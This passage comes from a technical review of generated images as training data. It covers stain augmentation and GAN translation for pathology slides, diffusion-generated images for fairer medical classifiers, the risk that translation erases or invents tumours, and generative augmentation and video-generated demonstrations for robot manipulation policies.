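| Image-to-image network | 0.918 | 0.946 |

Tellez and colleagues trained the image-to-image network, a form of image translation, to restore the original colours of images they had heavily recoloured. It was clearly the best remedy for colour variation when the classifiers were trained without colour augmentation, but it added nothing when they were trained on varied colours. Normalizing one whole slide took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours, depending on the method.

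Colour augmentation works so well here because laboratories differ mainly in colour, and a short formula can imitate those differences. A generator that produces realistic stains therefore has to improve on a method that takes almost no extra effort. The same may apply to MRI. *A Contrast Augmentation Approach to Improve Multi-Scanner Generalization in MRI* describes a simple way of varying image intensities during training. A model trained this way on scans from one scanner gave results about as consistent across scanners as those of a model trained on scans from many.

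### Translating slides between hospitals

Wagner, Khalili and colleagues (2021), in *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations*, found that their GAN, HistAuGAN, had an advantage over ordinary colour augmentation. One network encodes the structure of the tissue and another encodes its colouring. A generator then combines the structure from one slide with the colouring of another hospital's slides, or with a mixture of two hospitals' colouring.

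In the HistAuGAN study, tumour classifiers were trained on slides from one of five hospitals and tested on the other four, and this was repeated for each hospital. HistAuGAN outperformed colour augmentation on every outside hospital. Its precision-recall score for tumours also varied less between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for colour augmentation and 0.22 for rotations and flips.

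Wagner et al. did not run any stain normalization method. They released a version of HistAuGAN trained on slides from all five hospitals. If they used that version in the experiment, the generator was trained on unlabelled slides from the test hospitals, and the result counts as domain adaptation. Ordinary colour augmentation did not use those slides.

In *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) present a GAN that treats all stains as one continuous range and can generate new ones at random. It doesn't require information about which hospital a slide came from. They report average improvements of 15.7% in F1 score for classifying tissue and 7.3% in a measure of how well a network finds and outlines cell nuclei.

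The benefit of adding more restyled images may level off. In *StyPath* (2020), 300 restyled images per class raised a tissue classifier's accuracy from 85.2% to about 88.5%, while 10,000 per class raised it to 88.2%.

### Rare diseases and small groups of patients

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) report the broadest test of generated medical images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The models take a diagnosis as input, and sometimes also the hospital or a patient attribute such as sex.

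The generated set keeps the original proportions of diagnoses but gives every group an equal share. If y is the diagnosis and a is an attribute with k possible values, the program draws each pair with probability

p(y, a) = p(y) · 1/k

For example, if 90% of the real images of a disease show men, only half of the generated images show men. A classifier then learns from both the real and generated images. The team also measured the fairness gap, the difference in performance between the groups on which the classifier does best and worst.

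| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | Three hospitals | CheXpert, a public US collection | Patients in Hawaii and California |
| Did the generator see target images? | No | No | Yes, unlabelled |
| Target conditions | Another hospital | ChestX-ray14, another public collection | Patients in Australia |
| Change in familiar conditions | Gap between hospitals 20 points smaller | Race gap 31.7% smaller | Detection of high-risk conditions 27.3% better |
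| Change in target conditions | Accuracy 3.2% above colour augmentation | AUC 5.2% higher, sex gap 44.6% smaller | Detection 63.5% better, sex gap 7.5 times smaller |

On tissue slides from the unfamiliar hospital, training with generated images gave a relative accuracy gain of 48.5% over no augmentation, but only 3.2% over colour augmentation. This implies that colour augmentation alone raised accuracy by about 44%. The best version also applied colour augmentation to the generated images. These results agree with those of Tellez and colleagues, though the generator still added a small but useful improvement.

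The X-ray result is the best evidence for unseen conditions because the generator had no images from the target collection, so the gain can't come from imitating the target's style. Ktena and colleagues compare the generator to regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Their results for tissue slides and skin suggest that generated images help most when few labelled examples exist.

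The largest gains were on skin images, where the setup was more favourable. The generator had access to unlabelled photographs from Australia, so this is domain adaptation. The team had also cut the training data to at most 100 images of the less common sex, which was over-represented in the Australian test set. Giving both sexes equal weight would therefore help more on that test set than in most clinics.

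It is also uncertain how far the improvements in fairness would carry over to other hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing a model's reliance on demographic clues reduced fairness gaps on familiar data, but the improvement did not transfer under distribution shift. That research did not use generated images. Ktena and colleagues measured smaller sex gaps in their target conditions, but they could measure the race gap only on familiar X-rays because the other collection has no race labels.

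#### How good the generated skin images were

In a preprint of the same study (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists each examined 488 generated skin images and considered only half good enough for a diagnosis. On those, their first-choice diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a different group of dermatologists on real photographs.

The usable generated images were about as recognizable as real ones, but many were not usable. Some real photographs are also too poor for a diagnosis, and Ktena and colleagues argue that an image need not be perfect to help a classifier. The training set had fewer than 50 examples of melanoma, and experts had confidently agreed on the diagnosis for only five. A generator can produce thousands of new images from so few examples, but the examples contain little information about how much melanomas vary.

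#### Results from small datasets

Other studies also find the largest benefits where real images are scarce. *Modelling Stochastic Sensor Noise via Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Data Augmentation* used a diffusion model to generate training images for a network that outlines scars in heart MRI scans. These images worked better than a GAN's at every training set size, but the benefit shrank as the number of real scans grew. Adding more generated images did not always help, and the best ratio of generated to real images depended on the number of real scans.

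*Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* tested models on bone scans from four outside groups of patients. A model trained on 181 real scans from one centre had an AUC between 0.487 and 0.626 on those groups when looking for signs of cancer spread. The study reports that generated scans improved generalization, but this model was close to guessing and had a lot of room to improve, so a model that already works may gain less.

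*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of how radiology models perform in new settings, describes research by Brugnara and colleagues in which training with GAN-generated lesions raised AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933. It also describes a model trained on real scans from five hospitals that lost only about 1.2% of its accuracy elsewhere. The tasks differ, so these figures do not show which approach is better, but collecting scans from several hospitals is an obvious alternative to test.

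There is still little evidence from across hospitals for some kinds of generator. *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation*, a review of models that compress images and reconstruct them, found that few of the studies it covers explicitly examine generalization to new domains. Many of these studies used only a few dozen or a few hundred images, so small differences between methods may not be real.

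### Tumours that appear or disappear

When a GAN translates images from one hospital to look like another's, it can remove tumours, and this is easy to miss if the result looks convincing. The GAN learns to match the target collection as a whole, including how often tumours occur there. If tumours are rare in that collection, removing them makes it easier for the generator to fool the discriminator.

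Suppose a share s of the source images and a share t of the target images show a tumour. To match the target exactly, the generator must

- remove tumours from a share (s − t)/s of the images that have them, if t is smaller than s
- add tumours to a share (t − s)/(1 − s) of the healthy images, if t is larger than s.

For example, a cancer centre might have tumours in 30% of its images and a screening clinic in 3%. Translating the centre's images to match the clinic's perfectly would erase 90% of the centre's tumours. Translating in the other direction would add tumours to about 28% of the clinic's healthy images. Training pushes real networks towards a perfect match, though they don't reach it.

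Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated the effect on simulated brain MRI scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They translated between two types of scan that show the same tissue with different contrast. Half of the source images had tumours, and they varied the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They then used a separate classifier, which was 80% accurate on real test images, to look for tumours in the translations.

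As the share of tumour scans in the target collection rose, the classifier labelled more of CycleGAN's translated images as tumours. The network removed tumours when the target collection had only healthy scans, and added them to healthy brains when the collection had only tumour scans. Cycle consistency did not prevent this. According to *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, CycleGAN can hide features of the source image in the translated one, so translating it back can restore a tumour that a viewer can't see in the translated image.

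Cohen and colleagues warn doctors against diagnosing patients from translated images, and say they do not want to discourage the use of such images as training data. But a scan still labelled "tumour" after translation has removed the tumour will also mislead a classifier, as street scenes with missing pedestrians do.

### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to give both collections a similar share of each disease. Wagner and colleagues' data came close to this. Tumours appeared in about 7% of tiles overall and in roughly similar shares at each hospital, so their GAN was less likely to add or remove them. However, a developer with unlabelled images from a new hospital may not know what share of them show a tumour.

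Cohen and colleagues also trained a network on matched pairs of scans, each pair showing the same brain slice, using only the pixel-by-pixel difference between the network's output and the real second scan. This method showed the least bias. It still failed on tumours when the training pairs contained none, so it may not preserve the signs of a disease that is new to the network. It also requires two images of the same tissue, which few hospitals have reason to make.

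*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* suggests adding a loss that penalizes changes more heavily inside lesions, if experts have outlined them. This discourages erasing lesions but would not stop the network from adding a tumour somewhere else.

Another approach limits what the generator can change. Li, Hu and colleagues divide each slide into a small, blurred image and several layers of fine detail. If I_k is the slide after k rounds of blurring and halving its size, the layer of detail is

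h_k = I_k − enlarged(I_(k+1))

Adding the layers back to the blurred image restores the original exactly. Stains differ most in the blurred image, so the GAN makes its main changes there and only small adjustments to the detail. The improvement in outlining nuclei is some evidence that this preserves their position and shape, because otherwise the network would have learned from wrong outlines.

Researchers have also added losses that encourage the translated image to keep the structure of the original. In *Stain Style Transfer of Histopathology Images Via Structure-Preserved Generative Learning* (2020), one such method kept tissue structure clearer than the alternatives, but the researchers judged this by eye and could have missed subtle changes to cells.

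Expert review can give a rough error rate. A pathologist compared 40 tiles before and after HistAuGAN recoloured them. In 24 cases the two versions were hard to tell apart, in 11 the structure had changed in ways that would not affect a diagnosis, and in five the new tile was unusable for diagnosis. With so few tiles, the true rate of unusable ones could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. Half of the tiles showed breast tissue, which the GAN had not been trained on, but only two of the five unusable tiles came from that half.

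## Generated scenes for training robot manipulation

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task by guiding a robot arm or controlling it remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A neural network called a policy then learns to predict the next movement from the current image. A generated image is useful for this training only if the movement paired with it is still correct, just as a recoloured tissue slide is useful only if its diagnosis is still correct.

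Most demonstrations come from one room with one camera position, and a policy can come to depend on both. *RoVi-Aug* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that put a toy tiger into a bowl in all ten attempts, but failed all ten after the camera was moved 10 centimetres and turned 20 degrees. Large datasets don't always prevent this. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy trained on about 130,000 demonstrations, which took 13 robots 17 months to collect. The policy never picked up a Coke can from an orange tablecloth.

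### When a recorded movement still fits

*GenAug* (Chen, Kiami and colleagues, 2023) sets out the condition for altering such recordings safely. A generator changes a camera image o to o′, and the policy trains on the pair (o′, a), where a is the movement recorded with the original image. The new pair is valid only if that movement would still accomplish the task in the new scene.

Suppose a robot is recorded closing a two-fingered gripper around a soup can. Adding a checked tablecloth under the can doesn't change the can's position or width, so the same grasp works. But if the generator turns the can into a wide bowl, the fingers would hit the rim, and the policy would learn a grasp that fails. Adding a bottle to the scene can also make the recorded motion unsuitable as a training label, because the arm might knock the bottle over.

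How much the object can change depends on the gripper. GenAug's robot lifts objects from above with a suction cup, so a box and a plate in the same spot need almost the same movement. GenAug deletes any added object that overlaps the target in the image. GenAug cannot account for weight, friction or softness, which affect whether a grasp holds.

### Repainting recorded demonstrations

Mandi, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) described in *CACTI* what they said was the first project to use a pre-trained image generator in this way. A person moved the robot's arm by hand through ten toy-kitchen tasks. The robot then replayed each recording 20 times while the person rearranged the other objects, which gave new real images for the same movements. Stable Diffusion added more objects to the table in the images. A single policy for all ten tasks succeeded about 30% of the time with rearranged and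 sometimes unfamiliar clutter, 15 to 20 percentage points more than a policy trained with only cropping and colour changes.

GenAug also repaints the target object and the background. The team recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks on one table and made 100 altered versions of each. The robot then succeeded in 85% of trials in new surroundings, such as a mock garage or bathroom. It succeeded in 45% of trials with an unfamiliar object to pick up and 52% with an unfamiliar object to put things on or in.

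Those trials had no comparison policy. In a separate test without running the robot, Chen and colleagues checked whether a policy chose the right points for picking and placing. They report that GenAug raised accuracy in new surroundings from 38% to 80%, although their results for the individual tasks average 90%.

ROSIE, the method from Yu and colleagues, uses the much larger set of 130,000 demonstrations. A language model suggests a change, a detector finds the region to alter, and Google's Imagen Editor repaints it in every frame. The team fine-tuned their existing policy on equal parts original and altered recordings. The table gives success rates on a real robot, in per cent.

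| Test | Runs per policy | Existing policy | With ROSIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near an unfamiliar container | 50 | 86 | 94 |
| Pick up an unfamiliar cloth | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| Put a can on an unfamiliar plate | 16 | 13 | 44 |
| Put a can in a sink | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Pick up a can against a new background | 80 | 33 | 71 |
| Put a bag of crisps in a cluttered drawer | 40 | 38 | 55 |
| Pick up a can among unfamiliar distractors | 27 | 33 | 37 |

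The new sink task satisfies the condition. The original recordings showed the robot putting cans into an open drawer, and ROSIE painted a sink over the drawer, so the movement still ended in the right place. The cloths replaced crisp packets, which are also soft.

For the first three tests, the team also fine-tuned a policy on the new instructions with the original images. It scored 78%, 30% and 25%, so the generated images contributed. The background test had no such control, so some of its gain may come from extra training on picking up cans. With unfamiliar distractors, ROSIE's advantage was one successful run.

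Yu and colleagues also used the altered images to train a classifier that detects whether the robot has completed its task. On real cluttered drawers, its F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.57, with no loss on familiar scenes. This is a safer use of generated images because the classifier only has to recognize the outcome, so an awkward grasp in an image does no harm.

### Changing the robot and the camera

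RoVi-Aug keeps the task and changes which robot appears to perform it. One network cuts the robot out of each frame, and another fills the hole. A version of Stable Diffusion draws a different robot with its gripper in the same position, and RoVi-Aug pastes it into the scene. Another model then redraws the picture from a slightly different camera position. The recorded movements remain valid because they describe where the gripper goes relative to the robot's base, which doesn't depend on the arm's appearance or the camera.

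The team collected 150 demonstrations of each of five tasks on one robot arm, either a Franka or a UR5, and tested the policies on the other, with ten runs per task. Mirage, an earlier method, instead repaints the images during use so that the new robot looks like the one used for the demonstrations. The averages below are calculated from the results for each task, with the camera in its original position.

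| Training | Average success on the other arm (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 8 |
| Original images, with Mirage during use | 74 |
| Images with the robot replaced | 76 |
| Five real demonstrations on the other arm | 32 |
| Ten real demonstrations on the other arm | 64 |
| Images with the robot replaced, and five real demonstrations | 92 |
| Images with the robot replaced, and ten real demonstrations | 96 |

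Generated images worked better here than a small amount of real target data, and combining the two worked best. Stacking cups, the hardest of the five tasks, succeeded in 30% of runs without real demonstrations on the new arm and in 80% with ten of them.

The generator, unlike the policy, was trained on images of the new arm. The team rendered 800,000 simulated images of each robot for this training, so a developer has to know in advance which robot to prepare for. The method also assumes stationary arms with similar grippers.

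Redrawing the camera view worked less well when the camera had moved further. On the toy tiger task, it raised success from 0% to 80% after a shift of 10 centimetres and 20 degrees, but success was only 30% after a shift of 35 centimetres and 45 degrees. With a new arm and a camera shifted by 25 centimetres and 35 degrees, the full method averaged 38% success over four tasks.

### Random textures against generated backgrounds

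Training a policy to ignore the background may not require realistic backgrounds. Teoh, Patidar and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024). For each of eight tasks, they recorded 50 demonstrations in front of a green screen and 50 in an ordinary setting. The green screen lets a simple program replace the background without estimating where the objects are. They then tested the policies in three new scenes, with about 112 runs for each combination of task and method.

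| Change to the training images | Average success in new scenes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Random shifts and colour changes | 70 |
| Generated backgrounds, objects found by a detector | 75 |
| Generated backgrounds, green screen | 77 |
| Random textures, green screen | 91 |

Random textures beat generated bedrooms and kitchens by 14 points. Faulty outlines cannot explain this, because both methods used the green screen. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the textures did better because they were more varied. A smaller test on two tasks supports this: plain colours gave 65%, computer-made noise 66% and a varied collection of textures 87%. Textures also took about 0.01 seconds per frame, compared with 0.9 seconds for a generated background.

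The generated backgrounds came from a fast version of Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "photorealistic kitchen", so better prompts might narrow the gap. A green screen also has to be set up before demonstrations are recorded, whereas GenAug and ROSIE can alter old recordings. Still, the result agrees with the Waterbirds experiments, where the new backgrounds did not have to be realistic either.

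The results are different for unfamiliar objects. In simulation, Chen and colleagues compared GenAug with using random photographs as backgrounds and with pasting in real objects cut out of photographs. The table gives success rates in per cent for 10 and 100 demonstrations, averaged over the two networks they tested.

| Change to the training images | New surroundings | New object to pick up | New object to place on or in |
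|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 12 | 51 / 60 | 36 / 49 |
| Random backgrounds | 69 / 67 | 47 / 54 | 16 / 27 |
| Pasted real objects | 53 / 69 | 66 / 79 | 61 / 79 |
| GenAug | 58 / 75 | 77 / 85 | 80 / 85 |

Random backgrounds did well in new surroundings but made the policies worse with new objects, possibly because the familiar objects were the only thing that never changed. GenAug's advantage was clearest with new objects and few demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, pasting real objects came within about six points of GenAug.

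### Generating the whole demonstration

Repainting cannot teach a robot a movement that nobody recorded. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, generate the movement as well, in four steps:

1. They fine-tune a video generator, usually the open model WAN 2.1, on recordings of the robot so that it learns how the robot's body moves.
2. They give the generator a photograph of a scene and an instruction such as "water the flowers", and it produces a video of the robot carrying it out.
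3. An inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two frames and estimates the movements between them, labels the video with actions.
4. A policy trains on the videos and the estimated actions.

The inverse dynamics model learns from real recordings, for which the true movements are known. It receives only images, without instructions, so it can label an unfamiliar task as long as the robot's body moves in familiar ways.

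The team fine-tuned the generator on 2,884 recordings of a Fourier GR1 humanoid robot picking up and placing objects in one laboratory. Policies trained only on generated videos averaged 43.2% on 14 new kinds of task in the same laboratory, such as opening a laptop or using a vacuum cleaner, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the original recordings. On 13 tasks across ten new environments, they averaged 28.5%, compared with 0% for the policy trained on recordings. Each task had ten runs, and partly completed runs earned partial credit.

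Any success by a robot in a room where nobody has demonstrated a task is notable, but the rooms were not entirely unseen. The team photographed each one to give the generator its starting images, so the method effectively had unlabelled images from the target conditions. The comparison policy had neither these photographs nor any training on the new tasks. A policy trained on the old recordings with random or repainted backgrounds would have been a stronger comparison, at least on the six tasks that needed only picking and placing.

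#### Wrong physics and wrong actions

A generated demonstration can fail in two ways. The video may show something impossible, such as a cup rising before the fingers have closed around it. A real robot that copies the hand's movement will then fail to lift the cup, even if the inverse dynamics model estimated that movement perfectly. Or the video may be physically sound, but the model may estimate the wrong actions from it.

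To tell these apart, Jang and colleagues replayed the estimated actions on a simulated copy of the robot and found that most problems came from the videos. On the Franka arm, a generator trained on nearly 50,000 recordings from other settings could depict the new scene but got details such as grasping wrong, so the team also fine-tuned it on about ten real demonstrations of each task.

They also built a benchmark to measure how often video generators follow instructions and respect physics. For one of the best models, NVIDIA's Cosmos, people judged that the robot completed the requested task in 53% of 30 videos set in new environments. Across the eight generator versions they tested, higher benchmark scores tended to go with better policies, so better video models should reduce the problem.

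### How many real demonstrations the videos replace

*DreamGen* directly compares adding generated demonstrations with adding real ones, though only for familiar tasks. For each task, the team started with 8 to 25 real demonstrations, then added either 40 to 300 generated ones or the rest of the real ones, which brought the real total to between 40 and 100. The table gives average scores in per cent for GR00T N1, NVIDIA's robot policy.

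| Robot | Few real | Few real and generated | All real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid (4 tasks) | 37 | 46 | 69 |
| Franka arm (3 tasks) | 23 | 37 | 57 |
| SO-100 arm (2 tasks) | 21 | 46 | 38 |

Generated videos helped on all three robots, but additional real demonstrations helped more than twice as much on the humanoid and the Franka arm. The third robot's result comes from a single task, playing tic-tac-toe, in which it scored 65% with generated videos and 40% with all the real data.

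A larger experiment used 240,000 generated demonstrations, about 10,000 for each of 24 tasks in a simulated kitchen. Figures are average success rates in per cent.

| Real demonstrations per task | Real only | Real and generated |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.6 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 32.1 | 39.9 |
| 300 | 49.6 | 57.6 |

Policies trained only on 10,000 generated demonstrations per task performed slightly better than those trained on 30 real ones and clearly worse than those trained on 100. The video generator was trained on 1,200 real demonstrations, or about 50 per task, and a policy trained directly on those would probably have scored about as well. The generated demonstrations were more useful as a supplement, raising scores by six to eight points even with 300 real demonstrations per task.

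Generating the data also took a lot of computation. It ran for 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per demonstration. By comparison, the demonstrations that people recorded for RoVi-Aug typically lasted five to eight seconds each, not counting the time to reset the scene.

In both experiments, the additional real demonstrations showed the same tasks in the same kind of setting. A developer preparing a robot for new rooms could instead record demonstrations in several rooms. Jang and colleagues note that π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 policy, learned to work in new environments by training on real data from more environments. They did not train a policy on real demonstrations from various rooms to compare with the 28.5%, so the result does not show how much of that recording the videos could replace.
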